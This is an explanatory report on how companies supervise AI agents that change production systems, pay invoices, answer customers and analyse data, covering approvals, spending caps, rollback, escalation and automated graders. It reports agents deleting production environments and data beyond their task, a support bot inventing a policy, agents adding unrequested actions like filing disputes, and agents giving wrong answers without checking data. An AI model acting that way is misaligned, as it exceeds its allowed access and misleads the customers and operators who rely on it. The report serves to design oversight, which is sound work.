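A rule about AI-written code would have missed the one incident that Amazon concedes, because an engineer, not an agent, changed the site after getting bad advice. Amazon admits that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. A rule based on which system a change affects would have covered the incident, without requiring anyone to decide how much AI help counts as "AI-assisted". Similarly, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) later announced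 a revised guideline for engineers that stresses outcomes over the choice of tools.

### How agents strain change management

Many IT departments base their change management on ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running computer services. It sorts changes into three types. Standard changes are routine, low-risk and approved in advance. Normal changes need assessment, approval and a scheduled time. Emergency changes, such as repairs during an outage, get faster approval and a fuller review afterward.

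An approval process works when somebody knows they are about to change a production system. At PocketOS nobody knew, because the agent's job was on a test system. Nobody had a reason to open a ticket, so even a perfect approval process would never have started. For agents, the production system itself has to block any change that lacks an approval.

Standard changes are safe to approve in advance because everyone knows the steps. An engineer who restarts a stuck server follows the same short procedure each time. If a company gives an agent the goal of getting the server working, the agent might restart it, change its settings or, as Kiro reportedly did, delete the environment and rebuild it. Approving the goal in advance approves all of these actions. It is safer to approve specific actions, such as "restart one server in this group, no more than twice an hour", and to give the agent a tool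 that can do nothing else.

For normal changes, an approver assesses a plan, but the agent may depart from it if something unexpected happens. One remedy is to have the agent prepare the exact change without making it. Railway's staged changes feature, for example, shows the user every addition, edit and removal. The user can discard any of them, and the rest take effect only when the user deploys them. If the live system has changed since the approval, the software should request approval again, because an approved edit to ten customer records might now affect ten thousand.

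Emergencies put the most pressure on the approver. Suppose the checkout fails at 3 a.m. and an agent proposes restoring yesterday's settings. The engineer on call has just woken up, customers are waiting, and her only diagnosis is the agent's, so she will probably agree. Reviewing the incident later is also less useful than it used to be, because an agent can take dozens more steps before morning. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make it worse. A company could limit the agent to reversible steps during an emergency and require it to stop after one failed repair.

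### Do approval boards prevent failures?

After an outage, managers often want more senior people to approve changes. Some companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that made them. The 2019 survey report from DORA, a Google research program on how companies deliver software, found that more formal outside review was associated with slower delivery, and found no evidence that it was associated with a lower share of failed changes. DORA suggests that slow approval leads teams to save up their work and release it in larger, riskier batches, and found support for this in its data.

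The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, had already reached much the same result using survey data from 2014 to 2017. Outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with how often changes failed. Kosli quotes the UK's financial regulator as finding that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher change success rates. Octopus Deploy and Kosli both sell software for managing releases, but neither produced the findings it quotes.

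These are correlations, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. If so, boards could be preventing failures that never show up in the comparison. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlated strongly with systems staying available, but sending every change to a board did not. This suggests that companies should keep their change management process but save close attention for risky changes.

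The data come from changes people made before agents were common. According to O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps*, ITIL's paperwork and meetings suited large, infrequent changes. Agents make changes even smaller and more frequent. A weekly board that spends five minutes on each change can handle 24 in a two-hour meeting. If agents produce 500 a week, the board must either approve most of them with little scrutiny or delay them. But the advice to make small, frequent changes assumed that a colleague had read each one, which is less often true now.

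DORA recommends peer review within the team, with automated tests and monitoring, and says this can also satisfy segregation of duties. It warns that adding heavier approvals after an outage tends to make things worse. Amazon's Treadwell reportedly announced longer-term investment in automated safeguards, which follows this advice, and temporary "controlled friction" for the most important parts of the retail site, which goes against it. The friction could give engineers time to build the safeguards, but would do little if managers left it in place.

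### Payments, purchasing and staff requests

Finance departments have long limited what one employee can do alone, and an agent that pays invoices needs similar limits. None of the incidents above involved a payment, so applying their lessons to payments requires some inference.

Suppose an agent receives a supplier's invoice for $1,840. It compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record (a three-way match). If all three agree and the amount is under $2,000, the agent schedules the payment. Any other invoice goes to someone in finance. The payment system has to enforce the $2,000 limit, because a limit written only in the agent's instructions could fail, as the written rules at PocketOS did.

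A limit on each payment does not cap the total. With a limit of $2,000 per payment, an agent that misreads invoices and makes 300 payments a day could still send out as much as $600,000. A daily cap of $50,000 would stop it much earlier, and a weekly cap for each supplier would catch a $6,000 bill the agent had split into four. The company can base these caps on its ordinary spending so that normal work rarely reaches them. A unique reference on each invoice lets the payment system reject a duplicate payment if the agent retries after an error.

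None of these limits would stop a common kind of fraud. A thief posing as a real supplier emails the company and asks it to update the supplier's bank details. The next invoice is genuine, the amount is normal and the goods have arrived, but the money goes to the thief. The agent that pays invoices should therefore not be able to change bank details. An employee should make that change after calling the supplier on a number already in the company's records. This form of segregation of duties still works with agents because it relies on separate access and an independent source of information.

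For the same reason, a second approver needs to see the invoice and delivery record, not only the agent's summary. The limit also determines how many invoices she has to check. If 4% of 1,000 weekly invoices exceed it, she has 40 to check, or about eight a day. Halving the limit might triple that number and leave her less time for the large payments.

For purchases, the spending limit and the second approver have to apply when the agent places the order, because the company may already owe the money by the time an invoice arrives. A list of approved suppliers reduces the risk further.

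The cost of a staff request is a poor measure of its risk. Replacing a laptop costs more than resetting a password, but resetting the finance director's password for the wrong person could give them access to every account. An agent could reasonably order the laptop within a budget and answer questions about vacation days, but someone should confirm who is asking before it gives anyone new access or resets a sensitive login. The agent should also look up the approving manager in the personnel records, since anybody can type a manager's name into a request.

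### Undoing a wrong action

Since no set of limits will catch every mistake, companies also need ways to contain and reverse them.

Separating test and production environments keeps mistakes in testing from reaching customers, but only if credentials for one don't work in the other, which was not the case at PocketOS. Replit's current design also separates the undo functions. Replit says that rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory but never changes the production database, so a developer can undo an experiment without erasing recent customer orders.

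Delayed deletion hides data at once but keeps it for a set time before erasing it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. With that delay, Crane could have restored the database within minutes. But somebody has to notice the deletion in time, and 48 hours is too short if an agent deletes an archive on Friday afternoon and nobody looks for it until Monday. The delay also doesn't help if the agent overwrites data, for example by setting every price in a shop to zero.

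The delay must hold even if an agent tries to delete the data immediately. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a Railway support thread from August 2026, an automated reply said that nobody, including staff, could shorten the delay. The customer had complained that a volume stayed visible even though every attempt to delete it reported success. An agent in the same situation might try something more drastic, so the system should show clearly that the deletion is scheduled.

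Backups cover overwriting as well, provided the agent can't reach them. They are safest in a separate account, under a credential that no agent holds, with a rule that prevents anyone from erasing them before a certain date. A company can lose everything recorded since its last backup, so with nightly backups, an accident at 5 p.m. destroys most of a day's bookings. Replit's point-in-time recovery instead keeps a continuous history, so a user can return the production database to a moment shortly before the error. Any valid orders placed after that moment also disappear, and staff have to add them back. Because a restore changes live data, Replit limits it to people who can already edit the database.

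Companies should practice restoring data before they need to. A test would have shown PocketOS that its usable backups were three months old, and could have shown Railway how long it takes to find a disaster-recovery copy. People should also be able to read the recovery instructions without asking the agent, since Replit's agent gave Lemkin a wrong answer when he needed to recover his data.

Staged rollout limits how many customers a bad change can reach. The company sends the new version to perhaps 1% of customers, compares their errors and orders with everyone else's, and expands only if the figures look normal. If they don't, software automatically restores the old version. If a shop takes 10,000 orders an hour, a fault that blocks checkout would stop about 17 orders in ten minutes at the 1% stage, and about 1,700 if everyone had the new version. Changes to settings need the same treatment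 as changes to code because they can do as much harm.

This matters more as people review fewer changes. The blogger paddo cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, showing a 31.3% rise in changes merged without review. In a survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, 94% rated AI-written code better than human-written code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more production incidents they traced to it. As paddo notes, neither source links particular changes to later failures, so they can't show that missing or poor review caused the incidents.

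Staged rollout catches large, sudden faults better than small ones. The checkout fix, for example, stopped customers from paying entirely by gift card. If 2% of the shop's customers pay that way, the 1% group would normally place about two such orders an hour, and the company would hardly notice they were missing unless it tracked gift-card orders separately.

Rollback also restores only the software. If the faulty version has charged customers twice, returning to the old one stops further charges but doesn't refund anybody. It also doesn't recall emails already sent, and a payment that has reached a thief's account may be impossible to recover. A company can leave itself time to cancel by holding outgoing payments until the end of the day or queuing a mass email for an hour, much like delayed deletion. When even that delay is too long, the company has to check the action before the agent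 takes it.

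## How do companies supervise agents that answer customers?

Companies mostly limit in advance what these agents can say and do, pass some conversations to a person, and review the rest afterward. Having people approve every reply would take too many staff and keep customers waiting. A company can hold a payment until the end of the day, but a customer may act on a wrong answer as soon as they read it.

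Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, said its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, in a 2024 announcement carried in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Spending one minute reviewing each would take supervisors about 38,000 hours, or the full-time work of some 240 people that month. Phone calls also leave supervisors no draft to read. At Sierra, which sells support agents, calls had overtaken text by September 2025, according to Sacra's investment research note *Sierra Becomes Primary Voice Channel*.

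### The Air Canada ruling

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia about a chatbot that gave wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

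Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within the 90 days. Moffatt had also phoned an employee to ask how large the discount was, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it would update the chatbot, but refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

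Air Canada also pointed to the correct page on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Finally, Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada failed to take reasonable care over a statement and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was, so Rivers had little evidence that the airline had been careful. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The sum is small, but the chatbot could have given the same wrong answer to many other customers.

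### The policy that Cursor's bot invented

In April 2025, a support bot for the coding tool Cursor invented a policy, whereas Air Canada's chatbot had contradicted a written one. A bug was logging Cursor users out when they switched between devices. When one of them wrote to customer support, the bot replied under the name "Sam", in an email quoted by eWeek, that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature."

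The user posted the answer online, where other developers took it as official, and several announced they were canceling. dev.ua reports that a Cursor representative corrected the answer on Reddit three hours later. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then apologized, and how customers were angry that nobody had told them Sam was a bot.

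The bot could only send an email, so spending limits and payment approval prompts would not have prevented the mistake. A supervisor reading that one email might also have missed it, because it sounded like a plausible security rule. When several customers report the same new problem, it is a sign that something has broken. An agent that answers each message separately will not detect this pattern, so the company needs an alert when questions on one topic suddenly increase.

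### Limits on what the agent can say and do

One response to both cases is to let the agent answer policy questions only from documents the company has approved. The agent searches those documents, drafts a reply from the passages it finds, and hands the customer to a person if it finds none. A second program can compare the draft with the passages and block claims they don't support. These controls might have stopped Sam's email. They would have helped at Air Canada only if the chatbot and the website had drawn on the same text, since a reply that correctly repeats an outdated document would pass the check.

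Agents can still fail when they have good documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a test in which agents serve simulated bank customers using 698 documents on products and internal procedures. Each task requires information from about 19 of them on average. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, even agents that were given the right documents, without having to search, completed only about 40% of the tasks. They misapplied the rules or took the right steps in the wrong order.

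Rules about money and identity are safer when they are built into the tools the agent uses. When a customer asks for $80 back for a broken kettle, the refund tool can look up the price, the date and any earlier refunds, and calculate the maximum refund. The agent supplies only the order number and the reason. If refunds over $50 need a supervisor's approval, that limit should apply to the whole order, so that two $40 refunds for one kettle still go to a supervisor.

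Support agents can leak information when the model has to judge a customer's identity. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) uses τ-bench, a set of simulated support tasks developed by Sierra, in which one model plays the customer and another the agent. The researchers added look-alike customers to the original data, in which no two of the 500 customers shared both a name and a zip code. When the agents' lookup tool returned every match, 13 agents leaked information in 192 of the 497 tasks they completed (38.6%). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers tested on fewer tasks, leaked nothing in the 11 they completed.

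A better model helps, but a company can also remove the problem by having the lookup tool return no account until the customer enters a code sent to the email address or phone number on file. The agent then never sees the look-alike's order and so can't reveal it.

Agents also do things nobody asked for. Sierra found that many models completed the expected steps and then added others, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card. The dispute tool could require the customer to press a button confirming that she wants to file a dispute. This is also an approval prompt, but the customer knows what she asked for and sees only one or two such prompts.

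### When to hand a customer to a person

Some triggers for escalation are simple enough for ordinary software to enforce:

- the customer asks for a person
- the refund is above the agent's limit
- the identity check fails twice
- the approved documents don't cover the question
- the customer has contacted the company about the same problem within the past week

Deciding when to hand a case to a person sometimes takes judgment, such as noticing that a customer is distressed or that someone complaining about a kettle has burned their hand. Brooks Holtom, a management professor, says support agents often have to refer cases to someone who can read emotions, judge severity and be creative within the rules (cited in Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). Models differ in how well they recognize such cases. Sierra reports that when customers grew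 frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models kept to their original plan.

An employee who takes over from an agent needs to see the conversation and a list of what the agent has already done. If the agent has already paid a refund, an employee who sees only a summary might pay it again. The record of refunds should come from the payment system, not from the agent.

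Handing over more cases also requires more staff. Suppose AI agents handle 2,000 conversations a day and pass 15% of them to staff. At ten minutes each, those 300 cases take 50 hours of staff time. If a new product fault raises the share to 20%, the workload rises to about 67 hours, even though the agents and their handover rules haven't changed. A company with only 50 hours of staff time available must then make customers wait or change the rules so that agents hand over fewer cases.

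### Two companies that kept more people than planned

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank decided to keep the jobs and apologized to the employees. It told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations." The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

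Both claims about calls could be true. The bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week that employees would otherwise have answered, while other demand grew by more. Callers it failed to help may also have called back. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes the bot's job as sorting incoming calls, so employees still had to deal with many of them. The bank has not published figures that would settle the question.

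In 2024 Klarna said its AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats and did the work of 700 full-time human agents. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had led to lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, though this was less of a reversal than many headlines suggested.

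But Siemiatkowski denied that the AI had failed, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports his claim that it was taking on more of the work. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) gives the company's figures from that November, including $60 million in savings. Klarna has kept its AI but stopped treating human service mainly as a cost. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, describes the current plan, in which AI handles basic requests and everyone who wants a person should get one. Some of the human agents are enthusiastic customers who work part-time.

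All the figures come from Klarna, which benefits from looking both efficient and attentive. Nobody knows how many other companies have made similar changes. Bussewitz found that rehiring after AI-related job cuts had become common enough to be nicknamed the "AI boomerang," but that it was hard to tell how often it happened because companies don't always announce it.

### Conversations that only look resolved

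Support departments often track containment, the share of conversations that end without a human agent. It's easy to measure, but a customer who gives up is counted the same as one who got her refund. Moffatt's chat with Air Canada's chatbot would probably have counted as a success too, since the chatbot answered his question, though wrongly, and he then booked.

Suppose an agent closes 700 of 1,000 conversations without a person, a containment rate of 70%. A follow-up finds that it solved the problem in 560 of them, while 90 customers gave up and 50 left believing a wrong answer. The agent therefore solved only 56% of the 1,000 problems. Hiding the button that reaches a person would raise containment and probably lower the share of problems solved. Mitchell warns that service gets worse when a company makes a measure like containment its goal.

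The definition of a resolution also affects what companies pay. Sacra estimates that Sierra charges roughly $0.99 to $1.50 per successful resolution, so a buyer needs to know whether a case counts as resolved when the customer stops replying. A contract could exclude cases where the customer comes back about the same problem within a week, through any channel.

Repeat contacts are a better measure than containment, and Klarna announced that they fell by 25% and that customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Both results are encouraging, but customers who give up also have short conversations and may never return. The AI may also have received easier questions. A company could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning similar requests to the agent or an employee, then checking its records to see whether the problem was solved.

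Researchers have made a similar mistake in tests of support agents. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau* that τ-bench left out attempts in which the agent repeatedly produced an empty reply or an unreadable tool request. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its airline attempts with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. Counting those attempts as failures lowered its score to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the scores of strong models, which rarely fail in this way.

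### Grading every conversation

An automated reviewer can grade every conversation, whereas a team leader had time for only a few. It uses the transcript, the relevant policy and the log of the agent's actions to check, for example, whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before discussing an order, whether the policy supports what the agent told the customer, and whether a customer who asked for a person got one. Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*, an interview by one of Sierra's investors, describes "supervisor" agents that review other agents' work, and AI that picks out problem conversations for people to read.

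Ordinary software can answer some questions better than a model. If the agent wrote that it had refunded $80, a program can look for an $80 payment. *Counsel* (2026) explains that τ-bench works this way, comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the correct result and checking that the agent gave the customer any required confirmation. Real conversations have no predefined correct result, so a company still needs a model to judge whether an explanation was accurate or a refusal was justified.

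The company then has to check the model that grades the conversations. Suppose experienced employees read 500 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated grades and find serious errors in 25.

| | Employees found an error | Employees found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flagged it | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Grader passed it | 5 | 456 | 461 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The grader catches 80% of the errors (20 of 25) and wrongly flags 4% of the good conversations (19 of 475). These rates are more useful than its 95% agreement with the employees (476 of 500 conversations), because errors are so rare that a grader that passed every conversation would also agree on 95%.

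The company can use those two rates to correct the grader's totals. If the grader flags 8% of next month's conversations, the estimated true error rate is (8 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4), or about 5.3%. This works only while the grader keeps making mistakes at the same rates, so employees should grade a new sample whenever the company changes the agent, the grader or the policy. The 80% is also rough, because the sample contained only 25 errors.

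It helps to have two employees grade some of the same conversations, because their disagreements can reveal an unclear rule. In the look-alike customer study, the researchers compared a model's judgments with their fixed rule for detecting leaks, and the two agreed on 38 of 40 cases. In the other two, the model counted a leak where the agent had written text alongside a tool request. Whether such text is a leak depends on whether the customer could see it, and someone has to decide that before any grader can apply the rule.

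If the approved document is wrong, the agent may repeat the error, and human graders as well as the automated grader may mark the answer correct. Customer complaints and repeat contacts can reveal these errors because they don't depend on the document.

### Does the agent succeed every time?

An agent may handle a case correctly in a test and get the same case wrong the next day, because a model's output varies and customers word things differently. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k = p^k. If eight customers report the same problem, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of handling all eight cases correctly, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

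A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where someone can pick the best of several drafts, but a support customer gets only one answer.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes (c), and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. They then average the shares over all tasks. For a task with six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%, and pass^8 is zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also describes a simpler estimate, (c ÷ n)^k, which gives 10% for pass^8 in this example, so results from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

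*Bank-World* (2026) gave two models 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each.

| | Claude Opus | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in all eight attempts | 6 | 0 |
| Tasks completed in some attempts | 11 | 19 |
| Tasks never completed | 8 | 6 |
| pass^2 | 32.7% | 24.4% |
| pass^4 | 27.2% | 12.9% |
| pass^8 | 24.0% | 0% |

Gemini completed 19 of the tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus, but it completed none of them on every attempt. Opus is probably the better choice for a bank, even though Gemini would look better in a demonstration that showed each model's best attempt.

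An average success rate can hide how consistent an agent is. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every kind of request, and another might always succeed on nine kinds and always fail on the tenth. Both average 90%, but their pass^8 scores (the chance of handling the same request correctly in all eight attempts) are 43% and 90%. The second is much easier to supervise, because the company can send the tenth kind of request to a person.

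### How well current agents do

Strong models now succeed in most single attempts at tasks in the older τ-bench subjects. Yano and colleagues reported these averages over three runs in October 2026, after translating the tests into Japanese and repairing faulty tasks.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
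| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Scores on the original tests can also understate how well agents perform, because about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some of these tasks, a customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which to use, so success depended on luck.

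Banking tasks remain harder. In Sierra's test, the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all four of four attempts (pass^4). By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%. In December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test, with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which led Artificial Analysis' general index when it added a new workflow test, are not in the top three and may not have taken the banking test.

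If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be 2%. Its actual pass^4 is 20.6%, which means that it handles some tasks reliably and fails others repeatedly. A company that finds out which tasks the agent handles reliably can leave those to it and send the rest to employees.

These scores are for a model with a particular set of instructions and tools, and a company's own agent may do much worse. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build complete support agents from a business's records and a client's requirements. The best builder, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by human experts. Some of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells expert-built agents, but the gap is still a good reason to test any support agent before release, however capable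 its model.

A company can use past conversations to build its own set of tests that the agent must pass before it goes live. It might run 200 common requests eight times each, and repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions or policies. For an identity check, it could require the agent to succeed in all eight attempts. That would still be limited evidence, because an agent that fails 5% of the time would pass all eight about two-thirds of the time.

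Simulated customers also make these tests less realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with models playing customers on 165 τ-bench tasks and found that they behaved differently. In Yano's study, GLM-5.2 failed 63 retail attempts, and a model used to identify the causes attributed 36 of the failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. A real customer may send a blurred photograph, change her mind or mention two orders at once. A staged rollout therefore makes sense for a new support agent too, with employees reading every conversation at first.

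## How can a company tell whether an analytics agent's answer is right?

A company usually can't tell from the answer alone, because a wrong database query tends to run without an error and return a believable number. Someone has to check which definition, data and rows the agent used. In an October 2026 comparison, the two strongest agents scored between 59% and 82% on difficult data questions, and they rarely failed because of arithmetic errors.

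### From a question to a number

Suppose a sales manager asks, "How many active customers did we have last quarter?" The agent searches for tables that record customer activity, reads their column names and perhaps a few rows, and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The database runs the query and returns a number. If the result looks odd, the agent may revise the query before it writes a short answer.

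*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that does this for employees of OpenAI, which also sells the models and tools behind it. The company's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. Two engineers built the agent in three months, according to VentureBeat.

If a query returns no rows, OpenAI's agent looks for the cause and tries again. But Xu and colleagues warn of other mistakes that can "silently invalidate results", such as combining two tables in a way that repeats some rows, or mishandling blank values. A query with one of these mistakes still returns a number, so the agent may have no reason to look again. The manager is unlikely to find the mistake either, since a single query can be more than 180 lines long.

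### One question, two totals

A shop keeps this record of customer activity for last quarter, which ran from July 1 to September 30.

| Customer | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | July 8, 10:15 | Order |
| Ada | August 19, 16:40 | Order |
| Ben | July 30, 09:05 | Sign-in |
| Chloe | September 4, 12:30 | Order |
| Dev | September 30, 15:20 | Order |
| Farid | August 2, 20:10 | Sign-in |

The finance department counts customers as active if they ordered something, which gives three (Ada, Chloe and Dev). The team that runs the website also counts people who only signed in, which gives five. This query produces the finance figure:

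```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer)
FROM activity
WHERE event = 'Order'
  AND time >= '2026-07-01'
  AND time < '2026-10-01';
```

Without the condition on orders, the same query returns five. Both versions are valid SQL, and each answers a reasonable reading of the question. But a board shown finance's figure one quarter and the website team's the next could see 67% growth when nothing had changed.

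Small mistakes produce other believable totals. Without the word DISTINCT, the finance query counts Ada twice and returns four. If it ends the period at "September 30", the database may treat that as midnight at the start of the day, so the query misses Dev's order and returns two. A query with both mistakes returns three, which is correct only by coincidence.

To catch a wrong total, a reviewer would have to know which definition the board has seen before, whether a refunded order counts, whether the company's quarters follow the calendar, how the database handles dates, and whether the data are complete. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks why use of one feature dipped in December, and the agent traces the dip to a logging fault that began in November. Even a correct query would have undercounted usage because the records were incomplete.

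### How accurate agents are now

*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The researchers work at Oracle, which sells databases. These are the scores for four of the models, each working as a single agent without extra help.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
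|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many files in irregular layouts | 82% | 81% | 79% | 22% |
| Company tables and policies | 71% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Reports using a database, documents and the web | 60% | 59% | 46% | 10% |
| Multiple choice on similar material | 70% | 67% | 56% | 3% |
| Clues spread across a database and the web | 61% | 69% | 61% | 9% |

Each benchmark has its own scoring method, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The tasks are also harder than the questions managers typically ask, so an agent may do better on a company's routine figures.

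GPT-5.5 scored badly largely because it answered 54% of tasks without opening the data. Across all seven models, such answers were right 7% of the time, compared with 44% when the agent had opened the data. The easiest check is therefore whether the agent ran a query, which ordinary software can confirm from the log.

When agents did look, they mostly failed by selecting the wrong part of the data or misreading documents. Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, found a similar pattern. On a benchmark of scattered company data, GPT-5.6 Sol beat o3, a model from early 2025, by more than 35 percentage points. Over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the question, using the wrong source or field, or mismatching names and identifiers, though this share is approximate because a model sorted the failures. Failures from broken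 commands had become less common, so a larger share of mistakes go unnoticed because the query still runs.

Benchmark scores are reliable only if the answer key is correct. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked two widely used benchmarks with human-written reference queries in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. They checked a version of Spider 2.0-Snow from before its team updated the answer key in October 2025. Many of the errors resemble those in the shop example, such as a missing DISTINCT or a period that ends a day early. Another reference query answered a question about grades 1 to 12 with enrollment figures that included kindergarten.

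Jin and colleagues then corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and retested 16 agents. One agent's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, while another agent fell from second to eleventh. They did not check the five benchmarks that Sourati and colleagues used, so the scores on those benchmarks could be too high or too low. A company would do better to test agents on its own questions than to choose one for a lead of a few points on a leaderboard.

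### Agreed definitions

A semantic layer is a shared description of a company's data. According to MIT CISR, a research center at MIT's business school, it covers what the data mean to the business, how they relate to other data and what rules they must follow. An entry in a shop's semantic layer might define an active customer as "anyone with at least one order in the calendar quarter, counted once, including refunded orders", and name finance as the definition's owner.

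In the strictest version, the agent chooses only a metric and a period, and ordinary software builds the query from the approved definition. The agent can still choose the wrong metric, but it can't change how a metric is calculated. In a looser version, the agent reads the definition and writes the SQL itself, so it may misapply or ignore the definition.

Research on giving agents written descriptions of the data has had mixed results. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write such a description, called a semantic layer, from each benchmark's data. It raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for two weaker models that often gave up, but made almost no difference to the three strongest. Those models sometimes relied on the description instead of looking at the data. Opus 5.5 stopped using its tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started in only 11. When the strong models stopped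 looking, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. In one case, GPT-5.4 opened the right file without a layer and correctly answered "São Paulo". With a layer that named the file and included an instruction to verify values, it repeatedly answered "Lima" without opening anything.

Patel and colleagues got a much better result with a short page of instructions, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote after studying 12 sample questions. The page explained, for example, when to remove duplicates and how to handle the end of a date range. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on 42 new questions, or about eight more correct answers. A far longer description of the databases' structure lowered accuracy slightly. Strong agents may therefore gain more from a list of likely mistakes than from a guide to the tables. Neither study tested definitions that a company's departments had agreed on. Departments would have to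 agree on what counts as an active customer before anyone could say whether the shop had three or five.

VentureBeat's surveys seem to suggest that semantic layers make wrong answers more common. *57% of enterprises have watched AI agents be confidently wrong* covers 101 companies surveyed in June 2026. Among those that had a governed layer or were building one, 78% had seen an agent give a confident wrong answer because business context was missing or inconsistent, compared with 20% of those with no plans for one. In the July survey, reported in Renascence's *Enterprises with AI context layers report agent failures* (2026), 68% of all respondents had traced at least one wrong answer to this cause, and 37% had traced more than one. Companies with a governed layer again reported such errors more than twice as often.

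VentureBeat's *Agent context layers* suggests that the layers help companies notice bad answers rather than cause them. This is plausible because a company with an agreed definition can compare an answer with it. But the June group also included companies that were still building their layer, and many of them may have started because of a bad answer. Companies with layers may also ask their agents more questions. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

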